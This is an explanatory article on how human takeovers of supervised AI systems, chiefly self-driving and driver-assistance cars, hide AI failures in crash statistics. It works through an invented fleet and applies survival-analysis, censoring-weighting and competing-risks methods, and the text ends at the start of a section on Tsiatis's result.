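# How human takeovers hide AI failures in deployment statistics

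## What a human takeover does to the record of a failure

A takeover happens when a person overseeing an AI system takes control from it while it is operating. Self-driving test cars, software agents and clinical AI all depend on takeovers as a safeguard, but takeovers make it harder to measure how often the AI fails. For example, a driver whose car is steering and accelerating by itself toward a stopped truck might look up and brake one second before impact. Pressing the pedal switches the system off, so the driver has control of the car for the last second, and it is unclear whether the crash should be attributed to the driver or the system.

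The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, studied crashes of Teslas that were using the company's Autopilot system. Its investigators could reconstruct the driver's response in 135 of them. In 82 percent of those, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). In 16 crashes at first-responder and road-maintenance scenes, Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before the first impact, according to NHTSA's earlier *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). Classifying crashes by who had control at impact would attribute many of these to the driver.

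A lawsuit in Houston concerns a crash that followed a human takeover. On August 18, 2025, Justine Saint Amour's Tesla Cybertruck failed to follow a right-hand curve on a highway overpass and hit a concrete barrier. She says that Tesla's Full Self-Driving system was driving as the car approached the curve. Electrek's *Tesla says FSD was off before Cybertruck crash* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as replying, "Logs show driver disengaged Autopilot four seconds before crashing." Her lawyer agrees that she switched the system off, but says she did so because the car was already going straight on, and that by then it was too late to correct. Fox Business' *Video shows Cybertruck nearly drive mom and baby off overpass* also reports the lawyer's account. Both sides accept the order of events but disagree about whether switching the system off four seconds before the crash makes her responsible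 for it.

A court will treat that as a matter of liability. In the statistics, if a crash like this is counted as a human failure, the AI's failure rate is lower than it would have been with nobody in the seat.

### Levels, engagement and exposure

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which requires companies to report certain crashes, briefly defines them. A Level 1 system assists with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system, which is what driver assistance means here, can control both at once, but the human must supervise throughout. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which can do the whole driving task. Levels 3 and 4 do so only within set conditions. At Level 3 a human must be ready to take back control on request, while at Level 4 nobody needs to be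 ready as long as the car stays within those conditions. Level 5 systems can drive in all conditions.

At Level 2, the human is always officially the driver. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from an education campaign on automated vehicles, states, "You are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged," and this applies even when the driver's feet are off the pedals. NHTSA also holds the driver of a Level 2 car fully responsible for the driving at all times. This establishes the driver's duty but doesn't help anyone judge how good the software is.

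The levels describe what a system is designed to do, regardless of who is in the car. Under the 2021 order, a prototype counts as an automated driving system whether or not a safety operator is aboard. A test car with a trained operator therefore belongs to the same class as an empty robotaxi. But the operator's job resembles that of a Level 2 driver, who watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and these takeovers can distort the records of both test cars and Level 2 cars.

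A system is engaged while it is switched on and controlling the car. Disengagement is the end of that state, whether the human or the system ends it. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) uses "disengagement" in this broad sense and notes that some California regulations limit the term to certain safety-relevant cases. A takeover is a disengagement that the human starts. It can be partial. In some of the Tesla crashes, the driver's hand on the wheel cancelled the automatic steering while the cruise control kept holding the speed.

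Takeovers matter more as the systems improve. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a growing class of supervised products that can drive an entire city trip while the owner watches. Several manufacturers plan to sell them from 2026 onwards. On most trips the human does nothing that a log could capture, and contributes to safety through a small number of interventions.

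A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, which is the miles, hours or tasks during which they could have occurred. Raw counts mislead because they leave out exposure. *Standing General Order* reports from July 2021 to November 2023 included more than 2,400 crashes of cars with driver assistance (Level 2) and nearly 340 of cars with automated driving systems. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes Tesla's large share of the Level 2 reports more to the size of its fleet than to a higher risk per mile. The reports cannot confirm or refute this, because companies don't have to submit the distances their vehicles travel. NHTSA warns on its page for the *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that it has not adjusted the counts for exposure.

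### Prevented, reassigned and caused

A timely human takeover turns a dangerous AI error, meaning one that would cause harm if nobody intervened, into a prevented failure. Four times in Phoenix, a Waymo test car was slowing for a right turn with its signal on when another driver tried to pass it on the right. Each time, the operator took over and there was no crash, so no crash report exists. When Waymo's engineers later simulated the same seconds without the takeover, the car turned and the two vehicles made contact. Waymo's logs include these four takeovers, but they also include a great many that prevented no collision. Schwall and colleagues found no simulated contact in more than 99.9 percent of disengagements.

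When a human takes over too late to prevent the harm, it occurs with the AI off. A record sorted by who had control at impact then attributes the harm to the driver, even though the software made the error. This is a reassigned failure, and the Houston crash is one if Saint Amour's lawyer has the facts right.

A takeover can also cause a crash that would not otherwise have happened. NHTSA's closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), sorts 467 Autopilot crashes into categories. In 111 of them, the driver's inputs had inadvertently switched off the automatic steering and the car left the road. Many of these drivers probably had not meant to take over.

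A failure reassigned from the system to the human can look the same from outside as one the human caused, because in both cases the human acts, the system turns off and the car hits something. In *The Tesla was driving perfectly—until it wasn’t* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving division, describes such a crash in his own Tesla. During a turn, the steering wheel jerked one way and then the other and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall. He does not claim to know whether the technology caused the crash. Classifying it would require knowing what the car would have done if he hadn't turned the wheel, and a log of his steering does not contain that.

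### An invented fleet

No real record includes what would have happened without the takeover, so the example below uses an invented fleet for which everything is known. Its numbers stay the same throughout. The fleet's cars drive 10 million miles with the system on, and the system makes 100 dangerous errors, each of which would cause one crash if nobody intervened. Drivers don't intervene in 10 of these cases. In the other 90 they take over, preventing 78 crashes and failing to prevent 12. Drivers also make 400 precautionary takeovers when no crash was coming, and 3 of these each cause a crash.

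| Event with the system on | Number | Crashes | In control at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous error, no takeover | 10 | 10 | System |
| Dangerous error, takeover averts the crash | 78 | 0 | No impact |
| Dangerous error, crash within 5 seconds of the takeover | 7 | 7 | Human |
| Dangerous error, crash 5 to 30 seconds after the takeover | 5 | 5 | Human |
| Precautionary takeover, no crash | 397 | 0 | No impact |
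| Precautionary takeover causes a crash within 5 seconds | 2 | 2 | Human |
| Precautionary takeover causes a crash later | 1 | 1 | Human |

People also drive the same cars manually for 10 million miles and have 20 crashes. That rate of 2.0 per million miles is close to the US figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*.

An analyst who counts only crashes in which the system was on at impact finds 10 in 10 million miles, or 1.0 per million, which makes the system look twice as safe as manual driving. With no human to take over, all 100 dangerous errors would have ended in crashes, but the 3 crashes that precautionary takeovers caused would not have happened. The system alone would have crashed 10 times per million miles, five times the manual rate.

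The analyst could not have discovered this from the fleet's logs. Of the 490 takeovers recorded there, 475 ended without a crash. About one in six of those, 78 in all, were prevented failures, but they look the same in the logs as the 397 in which the driver was merely being careful. The other 15 takeovers came before a crash. Of these, 12 were reassigned failures and 3 were crashes the driver caused, and they also look alike in the logs. If the analyst counts all 15 as manual driving because a human was at the wheel, the manual total rises from 20 to 35 and the manual rate from 2.0 to 3.5 per million. The software then looks even safer by comparison, partly because crashes that followed its own errors are counted as manual.

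### The pair and the AI alone

Both rates are calculated correctly. The rate of 1.0 describes how safe the AI is with a person supervising it, and the rate of 10 describes how safe it would be alone. Someone deciding whether to use driver assistance on the way to work needs to know how safe the AI is with supervision, while a company that plans to remove the driver needs to know how safe it would be alone and may learn very little about that from good supervised results.

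Even for the pair, the rate of 1.0 crashes per million miles is incomplete, because it excludes the 15 crashes that happened after a takeover. Including them gives 25 crashes on trips where the system had been driving, or 2.5 per million miles. How many of the 15 an analyst counts depends on the attribution window, the time after a takeover during which harm is still attributed to the AI. Senator Markey's office (2026) has criticised Tesla for using a five-second window when NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.

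Waymo faced both questions when it was moving from test cars with operators to cars without them. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the aim of its test drives as finding out how the system would perform if the company deployed it driverless in the same area. Schwall and colleagues accept that what happened with an operator aboard may have differed from what would have happened without one, and they publish figures for both. Over 6.1 million miles, almost all of them with an operator, the cars made contact with another road user or object 20 times, some of them as slight as a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. In 27 further cases the operator took over, and a simulation without the takeover ended in contact. That gives about 3.3 contacts per million miles as driven and about 7.7 as simulated. Two of the 20 real contacts came after a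 takeover and were moderately worse in the simulation without it, so these also look like reassigned failures. The gap is much narrower than in the invented fleet, and it depends on the company's own models of how other road users would have reacted, which Schwall and colleagues call informative but not definitive. Even so, a reader who saw only the real contacts would have underestimated the simulated driverless rate by more than half.

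Tesla's published figures measure the driver and the system together. Its safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles under supervised Full Self-Driving, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. The Next Web objects that such numbers are not comparable to unsupervised driving. Tesla prefers a comparison with manually driven Teslas, which it calls the most direct and statistically valid one because the cars and the data collection are the same. The invented fleet uses that same design, yet its system has either half the manual crash rate or five times it, depending on whether the crashes its drivers prevented are counted. The safety engineer Philip Koopman notes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the human who is supposed to be supervising the Tesla complicates a comparison of Tesla's rates with Waymo's.

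The crash rate with the system on can also change while the software stays the same. Suppose the fleet's drivers grow used to the system and take over in 60 of the 100 dangerous errors instead of 90. Forty crashes then happen with the system on, and the rate rises from 1.0 to 4.0 per million miles, while the rate for the AI alone is still 10. Drivers could plausibly become less attentive in this way because dangerous errors are rare. The system makes one per 100,000 miles, so an average US driver, who drives roughly 12,000 miles a year, would encounter one about every eight years. Krikorian cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which drivers were more than six times as likely to look at their phones after a month of using adaptive cruise control, a much simpler system.

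## How informative censoring biases failure rates

The fleet's rate of 1.0 crashes per million miles is 10 crashes divided by 10 million miles. This calculation treats each takeover as the end of an observation. The car drove some distance without crashing, then the driver took control, and nobody saw what the system would have done next. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who leave a trial while still alive. Their methods, known as survival analysis, give correct results only if the patients who leave resemble the ones who stay.

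### Hazard and censoring

Survival analysis studies the time T until an event such as death, relapse or a crash. For a car, T can be a number of miles. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, describe T with two quantities. The survival probability S(t) is the chance of getting past t without the event. The hazard λ(t) is the rate at which the event occurs at t among those who have got that far without it:

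λ(t) = P(t ≤ T < t + dt | T ≥ t) / dt,

where dt is a very short interval. If the invented system drove alone, its hazard would be 10 crashes per million miles, or a chance of 1 in 100,000 in each mile.

An observation is censored when it stops before the event, either because the study ends, researchers lose touch with a patient, or some other event makes further follow-up impossible. A takeover is an example of the last kind. In every case, the analyst knows only that the time to the event, T, is longer than the censoring time, C.

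The usual way to estimate S(t) is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each patient until that patient has the event or leaves. At each time t_j when events occur, the analyst divides the number of events d_j by the number of patients n_j still under observation just before. Multiplying together the shares that came through gives the estimate:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − d_j / n_j), over all event times t_j up to t.

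Crash rates usually rest on the simpler assumption that the hazard λ is constant. A car that crashes after t miles then contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood, and a car whose driver takes over after t miles contributes e^(−λt). Multiplying these terms for d crashes in a total of M miles gives λ^d e^(−λM), which is largest when λ = d/M. Dividing crashes by miles is therefore also a survival estimate that treats takeovers as censored observations.

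Both estimators need the following to be true:

Let T be the time at which an AI would fail if no human intervened, and C the time at which a human takes over. Standard survival estimators, such as Kaplan-Meier, can treat takeovers as censoring, but they then assume that runs still under AI control at time t have the same failure rate as all runs that would not yet have failed without intervention: P(t ≤ T < t + dt | T ≥ t, C ≥ t) = P(t ≤ T < t + dt | T ≥ t). This assumption is violated when humans take over because a failure looks likely. If they judge the risk correctly, the runs left under AI control are less likely to fail, so the estimated failure rate is lower than the rate the AI would have without takeovers.

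The left side is the risk among units still under observation at t, which the analyst can estimate from the data. The right side is the risk among all units that would have reached t without the event if none had left observation, which the analyst wants to know. The two are equal if C is independent of T, written C ⊥ T. Sometimes independence holds only among units that share certain characteristics Z, such as age or stage of disease, which *Trial emulation and survival analysis for disease incidence registers* writes as C ⊥ T | Z. The plain estimators are then biased, but an analyst who has recorded Z can correct them.

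Censoring is informative when it breaks the assumption. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who withdraw from a trial because of the drug's toxicity or because their condition is getting worse. Suppose 100 patients start a trial and 10 die in the first month. At the end of that month, 30 of the survivors leave, and 6 of the 60 who stay die in the second month. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of two-month survival is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. This estimate is correct if 3 of the 30 who left also died that month, the same proportion as among those who stayed. If they left because they were getting worse, and 15 of them died, the true figure is 69 percent.

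HIV treatment programmes in Africa have measured this error by tracing missing patients. *Overestimates of Survival after HAART* describes a Botswana clinic that knew of 29 deaths among 410 patients (7.1 percent) and had lost touch with 68 others. Phone calls and home visits showed that 40 of those 68 had died, which raised the total to 69 deaths (16.8 percent). *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment among active patients* reports that tracing a sample of missing patients in Zambia raised estimated two-year mortality from 1.9 to 7.0 percent.

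Clark and colleagues add that the bias is likely to be very small when few patients leave. In the fleet, where a takeover is the equivalent of a patient leaving, there were 490 takeovers and only 10 crashes with the system on.

### Takeovers come when danger is near

If drivers took over at random moments, simply because they felt like driving, the takeovers would not bias the crash rate. The miles driven with the system on would be a representative sample of the system's driving.

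Real drivers are more likely to take over when the car approaches the vehicle ahead faster than a person would let it, which is also when a crash is more likely. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with driver assistance. For one analysis they used 1,887 episodes in which the assisted car was closing on the vehicle ahead. In 308 of these the system disengaged within three seconds, nearly always with some driver input on record. They measured urgency by looming, the closing speed divided by the remaining gap, and compared the looming in each episode with what a model of human braking would have produced from the same position one second earlier. For every 0.01 per second of excess looming, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second were about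 20 percent higher. At a gap of 50 metres, that excess corresponds to closing half a metre per second faster than the model driver would.

Crash reports support the same conclusion. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) finds that disengagements before crashes generally followed a reckless move by another road user or a manoeuvre by the car that made the operator uncomfortable. But such reports cover only the takeovers that failed to prevent a crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) counts 26 of these among 145 crashes of supervised automated vehicles in San Francisco over three years.

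A takeover can be routine for the driver and still prevent a failure. About 60 percent of the takeovers that Wang and Zhou collected accompanied a turn, a lane change, or a stop at a traffic light or sign. Some of the stops were beyond the system's capabilities, and without a driver the car might have gone through the red light. These takeovers therefore can't all be treated as uninformative.

Reliability engineers face this problem when a maintenance crew notices a machine deteriorating and services it before it breaks. The time of maintenance then depends on when the machine would have failed. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) explains that the distribution of failure times cannot then be recovered without a further assumption. One such assumption is "random signs censoring", under which the chance that maintenance comes before the failure does not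 depend on when the failure would have occurred. For a car, this would mean that drivers catch the same share of dangerous errors after 10 uneventful miles as after 1,000. The assumption would fail if drivers' attention faded on long trips.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the drivers

An analyst who won't make any such assumption can still calculate the extremes. *Survival Analysis Part IV*, from the same series as Clark and colleagues' introduction, suggests running the analysis twice when a patient may have left because of poor health. If a patient who seems ill leaves after four weeks, one analysis censors them at four weeks and the other assumes they relapsed then.

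In the best case for the AI, none of the fleet's 490 takeovers prevented or preceded a crash that the system would have had alone, so its total is the 10 crashes already on record, or 1.0 per million miles. In the worst case, all 490 did, and the total is 500 crashes, or 50 per million miles. This range assumes only that each takeover corresponds to at most one crash and that the mileage stays the same. Both the true rate of 10 and the manual rate of 2.0 fall within these bounds, so these data alone cannot establish whether the system is safer than a human driver.

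The distance between the bounds is the takeover rate, here 49 per million miles. Real test fleets have had higher rates. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) lists the disengagements that companies reported to California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 in 2.7 million miles, or 83 per million, and the robotaxi developer Zoox had 593 per million. The system itself initiated some of these disengagements, but each one ended an observation of the AI. Bounds that far apart are almost useless for estimating a crash rate in single digits per million miles.

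Hong and colleagues instead treat disengagements as failures and use them as a proxy for the AI's reliability. In the invented fleet, this would give 49 failures per million miles, almost five times the rate at which the system would crash if no one took over, because most of the drivers who took over were only being careful.

### Weighting the crashes that drivers did not prevent

A narrower estimate of the failure rate requires information about the moments when people took over. In *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial*, Robins and Finkelstein (2000) analyzed a trial in which a large fraction of patients switched to the other therapy or stopped treatment. They censored each of these patients at the first switch or stop, knowing that this censoring was informative, and corrected for it with data on the patients' changing health. With the correction,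 they found that the drug Bactrim improved survival.

Their method is called inverse probability of censoring weighting. A patient who stays in the trial counts once for herself and again for similar patients who left. If three out of four patients in a certain condition leave, each one who stays gets a weight of 4. More generally, the weight is 1 divided by the probability of still being under observation, given the patient's record so far. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2024), in *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis*, build it up visit by visit:

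W = 1 / [(1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_v)],

where p_k is the probability that a patient leaves at visit k, having stayed until then. A logistic regression on the patient's characteristics supplies each p_k. The analyst then applies the ordinary estimators to the weighted data.

Suppose the fleet's logs identify all 100 dangerous episodes, 50 by day and 50 by night. Drivers see better by day and take over more often then. Each episode involves a single decision, so its weight has only one factor.

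| | Dangerous episodes | Taken over | Crashes with no takeover | Chance of no takeover | Weight | Weighted crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 48 | 2 | 0.04 | 25 | 50 |
| Night | 50 | 42 | 8 | 0.16 | 6.25 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 10 | | | 100 |

Weighting turns the 10 recorded crashes into 100, or 10 per million miles, which is the correct rate for the AI alone. Giving every crash a weight of 10 would produce the same total, but it would put 20 crashes in the daytime and 80 at night, when the system is equally dangerous in both. An engineer working from the unweighted record would see four times as many crashes at night and might spend the year improving the car's night vision.

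The example is simpler than real life because every episode on the analyst's list would have ended in a crash without a takeover, so counting the episodes would have given the answer. Weighting becomes useful when the analyst can identify only episodes that look dangerous in the logs, such as a rapid approach to another vehicle, and some of these would have ended harmlessly. The analyst can then measure how often the system recovers when the driver does nothing, and use the weights to estimate how often it would have recovered in the episodes where the driver took over.

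### Where the weighting fails

The method cannot work if some kind of danger makes a takeover certain. *NICE DSU Technical Support Document 24* (Bell Gorrod, Latimer and Abrams, 2024), guidance for the body that assesses new treatments for England's health service, gives a medical example. If every cancer patient with a certain general fitness score switched treatment, and the score also predicted survival, nobody with that score would be left to represent those who switched. Similarly, if drivers in the fleet took over in all 50 daytime episodes, there would be no daytime crashes to weight, and the weighted total for the 8 night crashes would be only 50. The estimate would be 5 crashes per million miles, half the true rate, and the analyst could not detect the error from the calculation.

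The method can become unreliable well before a takeover is certain. Bell Gorrod and colleagues say that it does better when a small or moderate proportion of patients switch treatment and is prone to substantial bias when most do, especially in small samples. The fleet's drivers took over in 90 percent of the dangerous episodes. If the analyst takes the daytime weight of 25 from an earlier year's logs, one additional daytime crash raises the estimate by 2.5 per million, more than the whole manual rate. Analysts often cap extreme weights to limit such swings, but this adds bias. A cap of 10 would lower the fleet's estimated crashes from 100 to 70. Attentive drivers make the AI harder to assess because fewer of its errors continue without a takeover.

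The method also fails if the driver reacted to something the logs do not contain. Medical researchers call this unmeasured confounding, and Xuan and colleagues stress that no statistical test can rule it out. Suppose the fleet's cameras missed the hazard in 40 of the 100 dangerous episodes, 20 by day and 20 by night, but the driver saw it and took over each time. The logs then show only 30 dangerous episodes by day, with 28 takeovers, and 30 by night, with 22. The weights fall to 15 and 3.75, and the estimate is 60 crashes, or 6 per million.

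When an AI records its own surroundings, a hazard that its sensors miss can both cause a dangerous error and be absent from the log. Wang and Zhou found signs of this when they reviewed 323 takeovers in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In about 30 percent of them, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible in the video but was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. The recordings do not show which component was at fault, or whether the car's control system had the same gap. Still, an analyst who relied on those signals to identify dangerous episodes would have misjudged some of the most important takeovers.

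The estimate can also be too high. If the logs flagged 100 precautionary takeovers as dangerous, as well as the 100 real episodes, the 200 flagged episodes would include 190 takeovers and 10 crashes. Each crash would get a weight of 20, and the estimate would double to 20 per million. The drivers had either seen that the 10 crash episodes were different or missed them entirely, and the logs did not show this.

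Xuan and colleagues also list infrequent measurement as a source of bias. A clinical trial can miss important changes between monthly visits. A car closing in on another can go from safe to critical in two or three seconds, so its logs need several readings a second to show what the driver was reacting to.

These limitations don't make the uncorrected rate preferable. Xuan and colleagues found in simulated trials that weighting did better than plain censoring in most scenarios, even when the analyst had left out a relevant characteristic. The exception was an unusual case in which two biases canceled each other out. In the fleet with the faulty cameras, an estimate of 6 per million is still much closer to the true rate than 1.0.

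### How many takeovers were needed

When the logs are too poor for weighting, an analyst can calculate how the AI's crash rate without takeovers depends on q, the share of takeovers that prevented a crash. The fleet's AI alone would have had 10 + 490q crashes, or 1 + 49q per million miles.

| Share of takeovers needed | Number needed | Crashes per million miles, AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.0 |
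| 2.0% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 49 | 5.9 |
| 18.4% (the true share) | 90 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 245 | 25.5 |
| 100% | 490 | 50.0 |

The second row matters most. The system alone matches manual driving if 10 of the 490 takeovers were needed, and it is worse if more were. So the software is safer than a human driver only if at most 9 were needed. Because 15 takeovers came shortly before a crash, the drivers themselves would have to have caused at least 6 of those crashes, and that minimum rises by one for each crash that one of the other 475 takeovers prevented. Someone who knows the cars and drivers can judge whether this is plausible, even without knowing q.

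Epidemiologists have used the same approach for missing patients. *Adjusting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up* assumes a range of higher death rates among patients who had dropped out of five African HIV programmes, and finds that overall mortality rises by 27 to 73 percent. Tracing studies like the one in Botswana help show which assumptions are reasonable, because they can discover whether missing patients died. No such check is possible for takeovers, because a takeover is a competing event that prevents the crash. The nearest substitute is to replay the episode in a simulation, though Schwall and colleagues suggest that giving each outcome a probability might be better than a simple yes or no.

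*Estimation of the failure time distribution in the presence of informative censoring* (Scharfstein and Robins, 2002) combines weighting with a sensitivity analysis. It adjusts for measured factors, then varies the strength of any remaining dependence. In the fleet with the faulty cameras, weighting accounts for 60 crashes and 50 of the takeovers. If a share r of the other 440 takeovers was needed, the total is 60 + 440r crashes, or between 6 and 50 per million miles. The true value of r is 40 in 440, about 9 percent, which gives the true rate of 10. The range is wide, but all of it lies above the manual rate of 2.0. An analyst who trusts the weights for the 60 crashes could therefore conclude that the system alone is more dangerous than a human driver, without knowing whether any of the other takeovers were needed.

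### Applications to real takeovers

No preprint appears to have bounded or weighted a real crash rate to account for takeovers, though the transport journals may contain a study that does. Wang and Zhou come closest, but they use the Kaplan–Meier estimator for the time a driver needs to resolve a conflict after taking over, not for a crash rate. The median was about 2.1 seconds when the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead. They stop observing when the driver switches the system back on, when the vehicle ahead drops out of the recorded signals, or after five seconds. They warn that losing the vehicle ahead may depend on the traffic situation, which would make the censoring informative, and they recommend testing other assumptions. They add that their data do not establish what would have happened if the system had stayed on.

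Wang and Zhou's model of disengagement is nonetheless very similar to the first step of the weighting method. It is a logistic regression that estimates, for each quarter of a second, the odds that the system will disengage given the speed, the looming and how quickly the looming is changing. Turning these odds into weights would require the actual probability of a takeover at each moment. Wang and Zhou cannot calculate it because they selected their comparison episodes from longer drives, and they point out that absolute probabilities require a continuous record of driving. A manufacturer that logs whole trips, including those without a takeover, would have that record.

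## Crash and takeover as competing events

Treating a takeover as censoring leaves out the fact that once the driver has control, that stretch of automated driving can no longer end in a crash with the system on. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, define a competing event as any event that makes the event of interest impossible. For example, a man with prostate cancer who dies of heart disease cannot later die of the cancer.

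Whether his death also counts as censoring depends on the estimand, the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate. If researchers want the risk of dying of prostate cancer in a world where people also die of heart disease, their observation of this man is complete, because he did not die of prostate cancer. If they want the risk in a world with no other causes of death, his death is censoring, because they don't know whether he would have died of prostate cancer. Similarly, a takeover is a complete observation if the question is how often supervised cars crash with the system on, but a censored one if the question is how often the cars would crash with nobody to take over.

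Young and colleagues warn that the second kind of estimand is hard to interpret in medicine, because nobody can specify a treatment that would prevent every death from other causes. Takeovers are easier to eliminate, because a company can do it by removing the driver.

Stegherr, Beyersmann and colleagues (2019), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, distinguish "hard" from "soft" competing events in drug trials. Death is hard because no side effect can occur after it. Stopping treatment is soft because a side effect can still occur, but nobody records it. A takeover is hard if the event of interest is a crash with the system on, and soft if it is any crash of the car, because the car can still crash under human control. In the invented fleet, the car crashed after 15 of 490 takeovers: 12 of the 90 that followed a dangerous error and 3 of the 400 precautionary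 ones. As a rule of thumb, Stegherr and colleagues treat an event as competing if it is part of the patient's course of disease or treatment and ends the recording. They treat the planned end of follow-up as censoring. By that rule, grabbing the wheel because a truck is braking ahead is a competing event, while switching the system off in the driveway is censoring.

### Hazards and incidence

Suppose an analyst follows each car in the fleet from when the system starts driving until the first crash or takeover, ignoring routine switch-offs at the end of a trip. The 10 million miles contain 500 such runs, of which 10 end in a crash and 490 in a takeover. Let U be the length of a run in miles.

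The cause-specific hazard of a crash is

α₁(t) = P(t ≤ U < t + dt, and the run ends in a crash | U ≥ t) / dt.

The crash hazard, α₁(t), is how often a crash happens in the next mile among runs that have had neither a crash nor a takeover so far. Takeovers have their own hazard, α₂(t). Both hazards are constant in the fleet, at 1.0 crashes and 49 takeovers per million miles.

The analyst obtains α₁ by dividing crashes by miles, as if takeovers were censoring events. Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher prove in *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (2025) that this is legitimate for the cause-specific hazard, however the competing event arises. The hazard refers only to runs that are still going, all of which the analyst can see. But they warn against reading such a hazard as the rate that would hold without the competing event.

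The cumulative incidence is

F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ α₁(u) S(u) du, where S(u) = exp(−∫₀ᵘ [α₁(v) + α₂(v)] dv).

It answers a different question: what share of runs will have ended in a crash with the system on by mile t? To crash at mile u, a car must first get there with neither a crash nor a takeover, which has probability S(u). With constant hazards the integral becomes

F₁(t) = α₁ / (α₁ + α₂) × (1 − e^(−(α₁ + α₂)t)).

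*Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) describes a two-step simulation that helps explain this formula. The first step uses the sum of the hazards to determine when a run ends, and the second uses their relative size to determine whether it ends in a crash or a takeover. For the fleet, 1 run in 50 eventually ends in a crash, and F₁ has almost reached this 2.0 percent limit after 100,000 miles.

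In 1999 the statisticians Fine and Gray proposed modelling a third quantity, the subdistribution hazard:

λ(t) = −d log(1 − F₁(t)) / dt.

The subdistribution hazard of a crash is the rate at which crashes accumulate among all runs that have not ended in one, including runs that a takeover has already ended. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, acknowledge that this definition has puzzled many people, because the denominator includes patients (here, runs) to which the event can no longer happen. A factor can raise the cause-specific hazard of an event without making the event more common, because the incidence also depends on the competing hazard. Fine and Gray used the subdistribution hazard λ because it corresponds directly to the incidence: F₁(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du).

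Putter and colleagues connect the two hazards with a "reduction factor":

λ(t) = r(t) α₁(t), where r(t) = S(t) / (1 − F₁(t)).

The factor r(t) is the share of runs in Fine and Gray's denominator that have not yet had a takeover. In the fleet, r(t) is 0.37 at 20,000 miles, so the subdistribution hazard at that mileage is 0.37 crashes per million miles, compared with a cause-specific hazard of 1.0.

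### More cautious drivers, same software

Suppose the software stays the same, but the fleet's drivers become restless and take over another 500 times per 10 million miles, at random moments unrelated to danger.

| | 49 takeovers per million miles | 99 takeovers per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-specific hazard of a crash, per million miles | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Cumulative incidence of a crash by 100,000 miles | 2.0% | 1.0% |
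| Subdistribution hazard at 20,000 miles, per million miles | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Crashes per million miles, AI alone | 10 | 10 |

The share of runs that end in a crash halves because more runs end in a takeover first. A company that advertised this share could lower it by asking its drivers to switch the system off more often. If drivers were better at judging when to take over, they would also catch more of the dangerous errors, and the cause-specific hazard of a crash would fall too.

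When both hazards change, the incidence of crashes can move in the opposite direction from the crash hazard. Suppose an update cuts the crash hazard from 1.0 to 0.8 per million miles, and drivers trust the car so much more that they take over only 19.2 times per million miles. The share of runs that eventually end in a crash is then 0.8 in 20, or 4 percent, twice what it was before. Allignol and colleagues found the same effect in simulations based on a trial of dialysis patients. With suitably altered baseline hazards, a hypothetical drug that lowered the hazard of cardiovascular events by about 10 percent and that of other deaths by about 26 percent eventually left treated patients with more cardiovascular events. They recommend analysing every hazard, including the one that is not of interest.

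Confusing the estimands can produce large errors. An analyst who censors the fleet's takeovers and applies the Kaplan–Meier estimator will find a 9.5 percent risk of a crash within 100,000 miles. This is almost five times the cumulative incidence of 2.0 percent, but far below the 63 percent risk if the AI drove alone.

Evidence on the first of these errors comes from drug trials. In *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024) compared estimates for 186 types of side effect in 17 randomised trials. Their benchmark was the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which estimates the cumulative incidence from censored data. Kaplan–Meier estimates of the risk were about 1.2 times as high on average, and five times as high in the worst case. Assuming constant hazards did little harm as long as the analysis accounted for competing events,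 which is somewhat reassuring for crash rates per mile. But the errors did not reliably cancel in comparisons of two treatment groups, and Kaplan–Meier understated the ratio of the risks by up to a factor of four. Comparisons of two driving systems could have the same problem if one system's drivers are more cautious than the other's.

### Tsiatis's result

None of these quantities is the crash rate without takeovers. That rate depends on T, the distance to a crash if nobody intervened, but each run shows only the smaller of T and C, the distance to a takeover, and which event came first.

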